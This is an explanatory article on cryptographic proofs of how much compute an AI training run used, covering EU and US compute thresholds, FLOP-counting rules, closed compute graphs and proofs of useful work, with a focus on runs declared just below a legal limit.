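# Cryptographic proofs of how much compute an AI training run used, and the case of runs just below a legal threshold

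## What is a proof of training compute, and who wants one?

A proof of training compute is a cryptographic proof of how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train an AI model. An outsider can check it without seeing the model or its data. Nobody has yet produced one for a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its day). Interest in these proofs comes from law and diplomacy, because several statutes and treaty drafts impose duties on, or ban, models trained with more than a set number of operations, and the count for a given model usually comes from its developer alone.

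### Training runs and how their size is measured

An AI model of the current kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values and repeats one step, up to millions of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of training examples through the model and measure how far its predictions fall from the right answers. In the backward pass, they work out for every weight which way, and how strongly, the error would change if that weight moved a little. This quantity is the gradient. Then comes the update, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. In the simplest version:

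new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, is a FLOP, and the plural is also FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

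A compute graph is the full list of those operations, with their inputs and outputs, that turns the starting weights and data into a trained model. The expression (a × b) + c has a compute graph of two operations, a multiplication whose output feeds an addition. A frontier model's graph is the same kind of list, with some 10^25 or more entries. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a model's graph under a stated counting rule. The rule matters because there is no agreed standard for what to count.

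### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two cryptographic tools let a developer prove something about a graph while keeping the graph secret. The simpler one is a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. If a developer publishes a commitment to its training data in January and shows an auditor some data in June, the auditor can check whether it is the same data. A Merkle root is a commitment to a large dataset, and it lets the developer reveal one entry for checking while keeping the rest secret.

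The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard illustration, the prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one of two balls is red and the other green. The balls look identical to the verifier, who puts both behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, brings them out again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time over repeated rounds. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The verifier becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red.

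That one-in-a-million figure is an example of soundness, the guarantee that a false statement passes the check only with a stated small probability. Practical systems use algebra instead of balls, and the prover can usually send a single file rather than go back and forth with the verifier.

A proof of training applies this to the steps described above. It shows that committed weights came from running a declared training procedure on committed data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the proof certifies the forward pass, the backward pass and the update at each step, and a developer can fold the step proofs into one certificate for the whole run. A verifier who knows the number of steps and the FLOP per step can multiply them to get the size of the run as the developer declared it.

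Some proofs that go by this name would not show how much compute a training run used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also covers a kind that takes less computation to produce, which certifies that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor picks. The computation needed for the proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps, which is attractive, but for the same reason the proof can't measure training compute. A model could reach that score after a short run or a very long one.

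*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training normally hide the data and the model but not the training process, because the verifier has to know which procedure to check. For a frontier developer, that procedure is often the trade secret. Newer designs try to hide it as well. For example, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes keeping the description of the model's architecture private and publishing only a commitment to it.

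### Which rules use a threshold, and who supplies the number

A threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule imposes duties or a ban. Lawmakers like compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and only well-funded companies use large amounts of it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is a poor gauge of how dangerous a particular model is.

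The first working example was US Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in 2025.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and remains in force. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission can also decide to classify a model below the threshold this way, and it can change the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,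 2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Three American states have settled on 10^26:

- California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes it as applying only to companies that have trained a model at that scale.
- New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
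- Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties begin a year later.

All three reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. The choice of threshold matters for models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one.

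Treaty drafts set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These thresholds are deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

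Under these laws, developers count their own training compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both the EU regime and the revoked US order relied on self-reporting, and that no technical means of checking such claims exists. In New York, the public may never see a figure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report that includes a model's release date, languages, intended uses and several other things, but not its training compute.

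From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an annual audit by an independent third party, but only for large developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A company whose own count comes out at 9.9 × 10^25 does not have to hire an auditor, so its count can go unchecked.

### The proposal that posed the question

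The same gap appears in the proposal that set out the problem of proving a run's size. In a 2023 post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page, David A. Dalrymple (davidad) proposed rules to reduce the risk of an accident while a model is still in training. The rules set two limits on the size of a compute graph. State or international inspectors must oversee any run above the lower limit, the Frontier threshold, while it is happening. They use a fixed share of the run's compute budget to test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, and they can pause the run if they see evidence of danger. Runs above the upper limit, the Horizon threshold, are forbidden unless a supermajority of an international expert board and all the countries that are party to the rules agree to an exception.

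Both limits would rise slightly every day so that capabilities do not jump suddenly when a pause ends, and the board could quickly vote to lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient. The size of a graph would include the computation used for earlier models that fed into the new one, with an exemption for old data.

Dalrymple left several tasks to others, including licensing, registering training plans, tracking chips, and verifying the graph's size with cryptographic proofs, especially for runs below but near the Frontier threshold. The design suggests why those runs need proofs most. Inspectors are on site to check runs above the threshold, but a run below it goes uninspected solely on the basis of the developer's own figure.

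A run's margin is the gap between its declared training compute and the threshold. Even a small margin can be a lot of computation. A run declared at 95% of a 10^26 FLOP threshold has a margin of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about what it took to train gpt-oss-120B.

### Who wants such proofs

Regulators have the most obvious use for these proofs, though none of the laws above requires them. The EU AI Act comes closest. It empowers the Commission to set measurement methods so that providers' technical documentation is "comparable and verifiable", as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief that Dalrymple reviewed, argues that self-reporting does not replace external verification. It also says that outsiders should be able to check claims about a training run without compromising a system's security or exposing proprietary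 information, a condition that makes cryptography attractive.

Treaty designers have a harder problem, because each side must assume the other might cheat. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their agreement for this reason, though they would verify compliance mainly by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) list proof-based verification as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Dong, of Tsinghua University, is more confident, and writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptographers' tools are already good enough to convince outsiders that an event took place without exposing a model's weights or data. That is true of small computations, but not yet of a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

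The appeal for developers is that they could show compliance and keep their secrets. A conventional audit forces a trade-off between the two. The Illinois law gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but lets the developer forbid them to take notes, make copies or remove anything from the premises. A zero-knowledge proof would make much of that compromise unnecessary, at least for checking how large a run was. There is little evidence that developers are asking for such proofs, though some have publicly called for verification and outside scrutiny more generally.

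Those calls multiplied in 2026 as "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI development, became a mainstream proposal. In May, the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing produced a plan for government talks on AI safety, which are likely to be vulnerable to disputes over access and verification, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Also in May, over 100 researchers and engineers met in San Francisco to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, including through zero-knowledge proofs (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down,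 and asked for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026).

A proof of training compute would serve only part of this agenda, the rules that cap the size of a run. Some pacing plans don't depend on such caps. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government might enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models. Inspectors would then need to check what the chips are doing, and the size of any single run would hardly matter. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, lists claims that a pacing deal might need to check. One of them, that training follows agreed code and data, is close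 to what a proof of training certifies.

Timing is another difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, or mid-2029 counting from June 2026. People who want a system sooner are planning to use other methods. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that inspectors evaluate the evidence on machines cut off from any network, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if and when they mature.

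## How do you count the compute in a training run?

A developer can work out the number of operations in a training run from the model's design or from the chips that did the training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes both methods, and European regulators now accept either. For ordinary language models, the methods usually agree to within a factor of two. The count varies much more depending on which computations are treated as part of the run, and existing rules differ on which to include.

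### Counting from the architecture

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense transformer, every weight (also called a parameter) takes part in processing every token. During the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number, and the chip adds the result to a running total, so each parameter costs two FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chip has to carry the error back through each layer and also work out the gradient for each parameter. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

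training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The usual abbreviation is 6ND, with N for parameters and D for tokens of data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula is an approximation that leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with each other. This compute grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 6% more. The gap is small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts. The study recommends a fuller formula for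 models trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP per second it could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for each other.

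The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example, a language model with one billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 hours of use on H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation:

370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

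(The guidelines round this down to 6.5.) The least reliable input is the 50% utilisation figure, which is a guess. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. At 30%, the estimate for the same model falls to about 4 × 10^23.

The formula can also estimate how long a run would take. Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 90 days at 30%. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates of the run could therefore tell whether Meta's figure was roughly plausible.

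Some recent proposals measure chip time without converting it to FLOP. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its computing in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), labeled by type of work. The log would show how a company divides its chips between research and serving customers, but it wouldn't by itself give the size of any one model's compute graph.

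### Checking one count against the other

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and lets developers keep their architecture private. They would still require developers to report estimates from both methods. In a sample of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so they propose averaging them to decide whether a model is over the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex, but at a ratio of 1.4 the choice changes the result by only about 1%.

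The EU AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider knows this once it has committed its chips to the main training run, which they say happens between a few days and four weeks before the run begins. The provider would submit its cluster specifications, expected utilisation and planned duration, then update the filing after training and again when the model is final.

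The main proposed way to verify the number is to look for contradictions. If the hardware and architecture estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, or don't fit other facts the provider has disclosed, the regulator would treat this as evidence of non-compliance. It could also make its own estimate from energy use, ask cloud companies for their records, or look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute.

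A factor of ten is so generous that a company could halve its true figure in one estimate and still look normal. More importantly, a dishonest provider can make both estimates agree by inventing a number of GPU-hours that matches an invented number of tokens. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures would not detect fraud, and that direct verification would need access to the hardware.

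### Which count a proof can certify

A cryptographic proof of training could make the architecture count much harder to fake. It fixes the number of steps and the sizes of the matrices in each step, which determine how many multiplications and additions the declared run contains.

In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the verifier receives a transcript of the training, the starting state, the final weights and a training algorithm that the developer declared in advance. It does not receive the number of chips or the hours they ran. The verifier rejects the claim if the algorithm's fingerprint is missing from the transcript, and also searches the transcript for a fingerprint of the final weights.

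Mathematics alone can't establish those physical facts. A developer could commit to a log of GPU-hours and prove in zero knowledge that the entries add up to a certain total, but could do the same with a made-up log. Confidence in a hardware count has to come from outside the proof, for example from inspectors or devices that monitor the chips.

So cryptography can't certify the method that Erben and colleagues prefer for regulators. But a zero-knowledge proof would weaken one of their reasons for preferring it, because a developer could prove an architecture count without revealing the architecture or dataset size. The proof could also use the exact number of operations instead of 6ND.

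An exact count needs an exact rule, though. Someone has to decide, for every kind of operation, whether it counts and for how much.

### Three rules for what belongs in the total

The EU AI Act's threshold applies to *cumulative* training compute, which the European Commission interprets broadly in its guidelines. Providers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", with a list of exceptions. They may use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true count was 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

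Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers wouldn't have to track minor techniques in detail if these added up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked.

Dalrymple's 2023 proposal is much broader than either. It counts all computation in the causal history of a training run, back to before September 2021. If the run starts from an earlier model or uses text that another model wrote, the compute behind that model counts too, as does the compute behind any models that contributed to it, and so on. The exemption for old data covers runs that start from random weights and use only data that provably existed before that date. A commitment to the data with a trustworthy earlier date could supply that evidence.

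### Choices that change the total

**Active or total parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. If such a model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, putting the larger number into 6ND makes the total ten times too high. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, because the others aren't used in the arithmetic for that token. The Commission uses total parameters in 6ND, but offers the formula only for dense models.

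**Recomputed activations.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recompute them later. Recomputing everything would add a second forward pass and raise the count from 6ND to 8ND. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of their count. A hardware count may include it, depending on how the developer measures utilisation.

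**Experiments and discarded runs.** Developers test many ideas on smaller models before a big run. The Commission excludes experiments whose only contribution is what people learned from them, and Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches. Dalrymple's wording is less clear. An experiment that led a developer to pick a certain learning rate is arguably part of the final run's causal history, but both of his examples involve models whose weights or outputs go into the new model.

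**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, and all three rules count it. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's initial training. According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

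In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing a token takes a forward pass, or about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on only a tenth of the tokens the model produces, the run uses 20 FLOP per parameter to generate tokens for every six it uses to train on them. Applying 6ND to the training tokens alone would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

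The imbalance can be far greater. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. They would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time.

A reported compute figure means little unless the developer explains whether it includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year used less than 10^26 operations. Only a separate clarification on Twitter established that this included reinforcement learning, as the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*.

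**Synthetic data and distillation.** Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples that the developer threw away. It doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher or to generate publicly accessible data.

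Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's text lists synthetic data generation as an activity to include. Dalrymple's rule counts both generating the data and training the teacher model.

**Combined models.** If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and merges them into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's guidelines add up the compute behind all the weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They admit that developers could exploit this to hide compute, but they have seen no evidence of it.

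**Number format.** Chips can store numbers with more or fewer bits. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed, at some cost in precision. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. Dalrymple would convert operations into "standard FLOPs":

| Format of the multiplication | Standard FLOPs |
|---|---|
| NF4 (4-bit) | 0.7 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 1.0 |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 1.2 |
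| FP32 (32-bit) | 1.3 |
| FP64 (64-bit) | 1.33 |

These coefficients are provisional. Dalrymple suggests basing them on experiments that compare training runs that differ only in number format. The values are close together, which fits Erben and colleagues' observation that a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one trained with the same number of operations. Still, a developer who switched from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could perform 43% more operations under the same limit. The list covers only multiplications, but about half of the operations in training are additions.

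### One run under two rules

An invented but realistic example shows how much the rules matter. A company trains a dense model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Two trillion of these are private text, which the company produced by generating four trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B and discarding half. All of this work used 8-bit arithmetic, while Llama's original training used 16-bit. For simplicity, the calculation applies Dalrymple's coefficients to additions as well as multiplications.

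| Computation | EU guidelines (FLOP) | 2023 proposal (standard FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating four trillion tokens with Llama | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Training Llama | Not counted | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | 6.8 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^25 |

The second total is nearly eight times the first, a difference far larger than the 30% error the Commission allows. The model is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 under the EU's own rule, but would be far above it under Dalrymple's. Erben and colleagues' rule gives an even lower total, 3.6 × 10^24, because it leaves out the text generation. The EU total would also fall to 3.6 × 10^24 if the company published all the text Llama generated, even though the computation would be the same.

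Dalrymple's total is a minimum. Llama's training data probably included web pages from after September 2021, some of which other AI models had written. His rule would add the compute behind those models, but nobody can reliably trace which model wrote which page.

The counting rule also determines what the company would have to prove. For the EU total, it would need to prove how much compute it used for its own training run and for generating text with Llama, including the two trillion tokens the company discarded. For Dalrymple's total, it would also need a proof of the compute used in Llama's original training, which only Meta has the records to produce.

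## Can a proof show that a run stayed under a limit?

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model came from a computation of a stated size, but not that the developer ran nothing larger. This makes compliance with a threshold hard to prove, because the developer has to show that it didn't exceed a limit, and a proof of computation is only evidence that a computation happened. A proof can still establish an upper bound on the compute used for one model, but only if every input to the training is accounted for.

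### Three claims about compute

A developer who is subject to a limit might offer to prove any of these:

- Work claim: "We performed at least X operations."
- Graph claim: "These weights are the output of this declared compute graph, which contains X operations."
- Absence claim: "We ran nothing larger than X."

The work claim is a lower bound, so it can't show by itself that a run stayed under a limit. A company that performed 10^26 operations could truthfully prove that it performed at least 10^24.

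Verifying a ban on large runs requires showing that none took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task from checking a developer's declarations. It involves confirming that known data centres have no unexplained use and that there are no hidden data centres.

Zero-knowledge proofs are suited to the graph claim. According to the survey article *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, the claim "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output" can be written as a mathematical assertion. The assertion corresponds to a transcript that lists the value at every step of the computation. If the output is wrong, no valid transcript exists. The prover must convince the verifier that a valid transcript exists, without the verifier reading all of it. For a training run, the input is the starting weights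 and data, and the program fixes the size of the graph, so the proof can also cover the graph's size.

There is no such transcript for the claim that a developer did no large run, because that claim covers every chip the developer could have used, in any building, over the whole period. A developer could provide valid proofs of a thousand small runs, and they would all still be valid if it had also done a large one.

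*Notes on software based compute usage verification* looks for a way around this for chips whose memory and speed the verifier knows. The verifier fills a chip's memory with data and keeps asking questions about it. If the operator has deleted much of the data to make room for other work, the answers arrive too late. Answers that arrive on time could therefore show that the chip is doing almost nothing else. Allowing one approved computation and little else would require a kind of cryptography that is far too slow to use. The method also can't reveal chips that the verifier doesn't know about, and the author thinks the note probably contains major errors.

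Other proposals rely on hardware. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would track a chip's operations and so could show that certain operations never took place.

### How a graph claim can cap a model's compute

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. The developer then declares the nearly finished weights to be the "starting weights" of a new run, performs one more training step and proves that step. The proof is valid, but the declared graph is tiny because it takes the weights as an input and omits the training that produced them, which used nearly all the compute.

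To prevent this, the verifier has to close the graph by making sure that no input contains the results of computation done outside the graph. The graph then includes all the computation that shaped the weights, so the verifier can read the total from it.

The old-data exemption in Dalrymple's 2023 proposal works this way. It applies if every constant, parameter and variable in the graph starts out as one of two things:

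- random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve)
- byte sequences that provably existed before September 2021, joined together in a random order.

A developer could encrypt a trained model so that it passes statistical tests for randomness, use it as the starting weights, and have the training program decrypt it. It is safer to generate the starting weights from a seed, a short random number that the verifier picks after the developer has committed to its program and data. The proof would cover the step from seed to weights.

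Such a seed leaves very little room for cheating. With the program and data fixed, a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 different trained models. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 bits per weight, has about 2^(6.5 trillion) possible combinations of weights. So the chance that any of these seeds produces a particular model the developer trained in secret is practically zero.

A timestamped commitment can prove that data existed by a certain date. Suppose a library printed a hash of its text archive in a newspaper in August 2021. The hash is a short string that serves as the archive's fingerprint. Anyone who produces a file with that hash today has shown that the file existed when the newspaper went to press. If the library had printed a Merkle root instead, a developer could prove in zero knowledge that all its training documents came from the archive, without revealing which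 ones it used.

Nobody can make a 2021 timestamp now, so data that no one fingerprinted in time needs other evidence of its age, such as a trusted archive's statement. Old data could also contain an AI model's weights or text it wrote, but only if the model was trained before September 2021, when the largest runs were much smaller than today's.

**Random order.** Without this condition, a developer could cut old text into single letters and rearrange them into whatever text it wanted. Even if it could only reorder whole documents, the order of a billion documents could encode about 28 billion bits, enough to store a model with seven billion 4-bit weights.

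The exemption is strict. A model that qualified for it in late 2026 would have no information about the past five years, so few companies would want to sell one.

### Building the limit into the proof

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose building the limit into the proof. Before training, the developer publishes a maximum number of FLOP. The proof for each step adds that step's FLOP to a running total and checks that the total is still within the maximum. If each step takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP and the maximum is 9 × 10^24, the total reaches the maximum at step 225,000, and the developer can't produce a valid proof for the next step. The check requires only one addition and one comparison per step.

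The developer also commits to its starting weights and dataset. This doesn't show where they came from, so proving that no earlier computation was left out would still require evidence that the weights are random and the data is old.

The developer could train the model further without a proof, but the new weights would no longer match the certified ones. A regulator could therefore require a certificate for every model on the market and check that the fingerprint in the certificate matches the weights in use. This check wouldn't reveal a model that the company doesn't release, which is a serious gap for any treaty that bans large runs.

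### What a closed graph can miss

A company that trains on data from after September 2021 may be using text written by another model, and so benefiting from the compute used to train that model. Suppose it uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on text from a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The proof correctly gives the compute of the smaller run but doesn't include the larger one. Since a zero-knowledge proof hides the data, the verifier can't check the text for signs that an AI wrote it.

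The company could attach a second proof, showing how much compute went into the larger model and that this model generated the text. The verifier would then add up the compute in the two graphs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* found in 2025 that nobody had yet built a full chain of proofs from raw data to a model's answers. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists as a research question how to extend compute accounting to synthetic data and distillation, and with what formal guarantees. Public web pages are even harder to account for because they come with no proofs.

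This is a bigger problem for Dalrymple's rule, which counts the larger model's training, than for the European Commission's, which doesn't.

The other gap is compute spent on models that the developer trains and then discards. If a developer trains 20 models with different seeds, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and keeps the best, it uses 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The graph of the model it keeps contains only a twentieth of that, because none of the numbers from the other 19 runs went into that model.

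This may not be cheating at all under the European guidelines, which leave out such experiments. For a stricter rule, one way to judge the leak is by how much information the choice carries:

| What the developer chooses | Information in the choice |
|---|---|
| The best of 20 seeds | About 4 bits |
| Which of a billion documents to keep | Up to a billion bits |

The choice of documents is more worrying. A much larger model could pick the most useful pages from an old archive, and the selection would still qualify for Dalrymple's exemption because every page is old and the order is random. Bits are a crude measure, though, because a good learning rate takes only a few bits to write down but may save a lot of compute.

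If the verifier supplied the seed last and counted how often the developer asked for a new one, the developer could not try many seeds and keep the luckiest. The developer could still do secret trial runs with its own seeds and use what it learned to choose the settings for the official run.

### Proofs of work from matrix multiplication

A proof of work is evidence for the work claim. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a way to discourage spam. In the version that Bitcoin made famous, the prover receives a random string and searches for a second one that makes the hash of the two together start with a certain number of zeros. The only known method is trial and error, so a solution is evidence of many attempts. The verifier can check it with a single hash.

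Those attempts have no other use. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, replace them with the operation that takes up most of an AI chip's time. The prover wants to multiply two matrices, A and B, and proceeds as follows:

1. It hashes A and B together with a fresh seed, and uses the result to generate two matrices of random noise, E and F.
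2. It multiplies A + E by B + F in small square blocks, adding up partial results as it goes.
3. It hashes the partial results. Each hash is like a lottery ticket, which wins if it falls below a set value.
4. It removes the noise to get the answer it wanted:

AB = (A + E)(B + F) − [AF + E(B + F)]

The seed has to be fresh so that the prover can't do the work in advance. The noise stops the prover from saving work by choosing easy matrices, because the blocks it has to multiply look random even if A and B are all zeros.

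Each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so removing the noise takes little computation. But this structure would also let a prover with all-zero matrices find the final product quickly, which is why the tickets come from the partial results. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that there is no significant shortcut to computing all the partial results, and the scheme's security depends on that.

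The verifier estimates the work from the number of winning tickets. In an earlier version of the paper, Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025) explain that a prover who does half the work should expect half the wins. With 64 by 64 blocks, each ticket takes about 520,000 operations, so 10^25 operations yield about 1.9 × 10^19 tickets. If the verifier sets the odds so that 10,000 of these should win, luck will typically shift the count by about 1%.

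In tests using 8-bit integers and matrix sizes from Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, the method was 7.8% to 34.3% slower than Nvidia's standard software. It doesn't yet fit ordinary training, which uses floating-point numbers. Komargodski and Weinstein list a floating-point version as an open problem.

It also can't show what the work was for. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) examines Pearl, a cryptocurrency network that uses this scheme and advertises its mining as useful AI computation. Pearl's checks accept random matrices, and Basu found no sign of AI code in the main mining program. Basu estimates that the network used the equivalent of 320,000 AI chips and did no useful AI work.

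### Subtracting from a known capacity

A lower bound becomes more useful when the verifier knows how much computation a data centre could have done in total. In the method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting, the operator shows that its chips were doing permitted work, and the verifier subtracts that work from the total to see whether enough capacity is left for a violation.

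A data centre with 16,384 H100 chips running at peak speed could perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the operator proves that 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP went to permitted work, at most 6 × 10^24 FLOP is left, which is too little for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the operator could prove only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving 7.6 × 10^25 unexplained. That is enough for seven runs of 10^25 FLOP, although the chips may have spent the time waiting for data.

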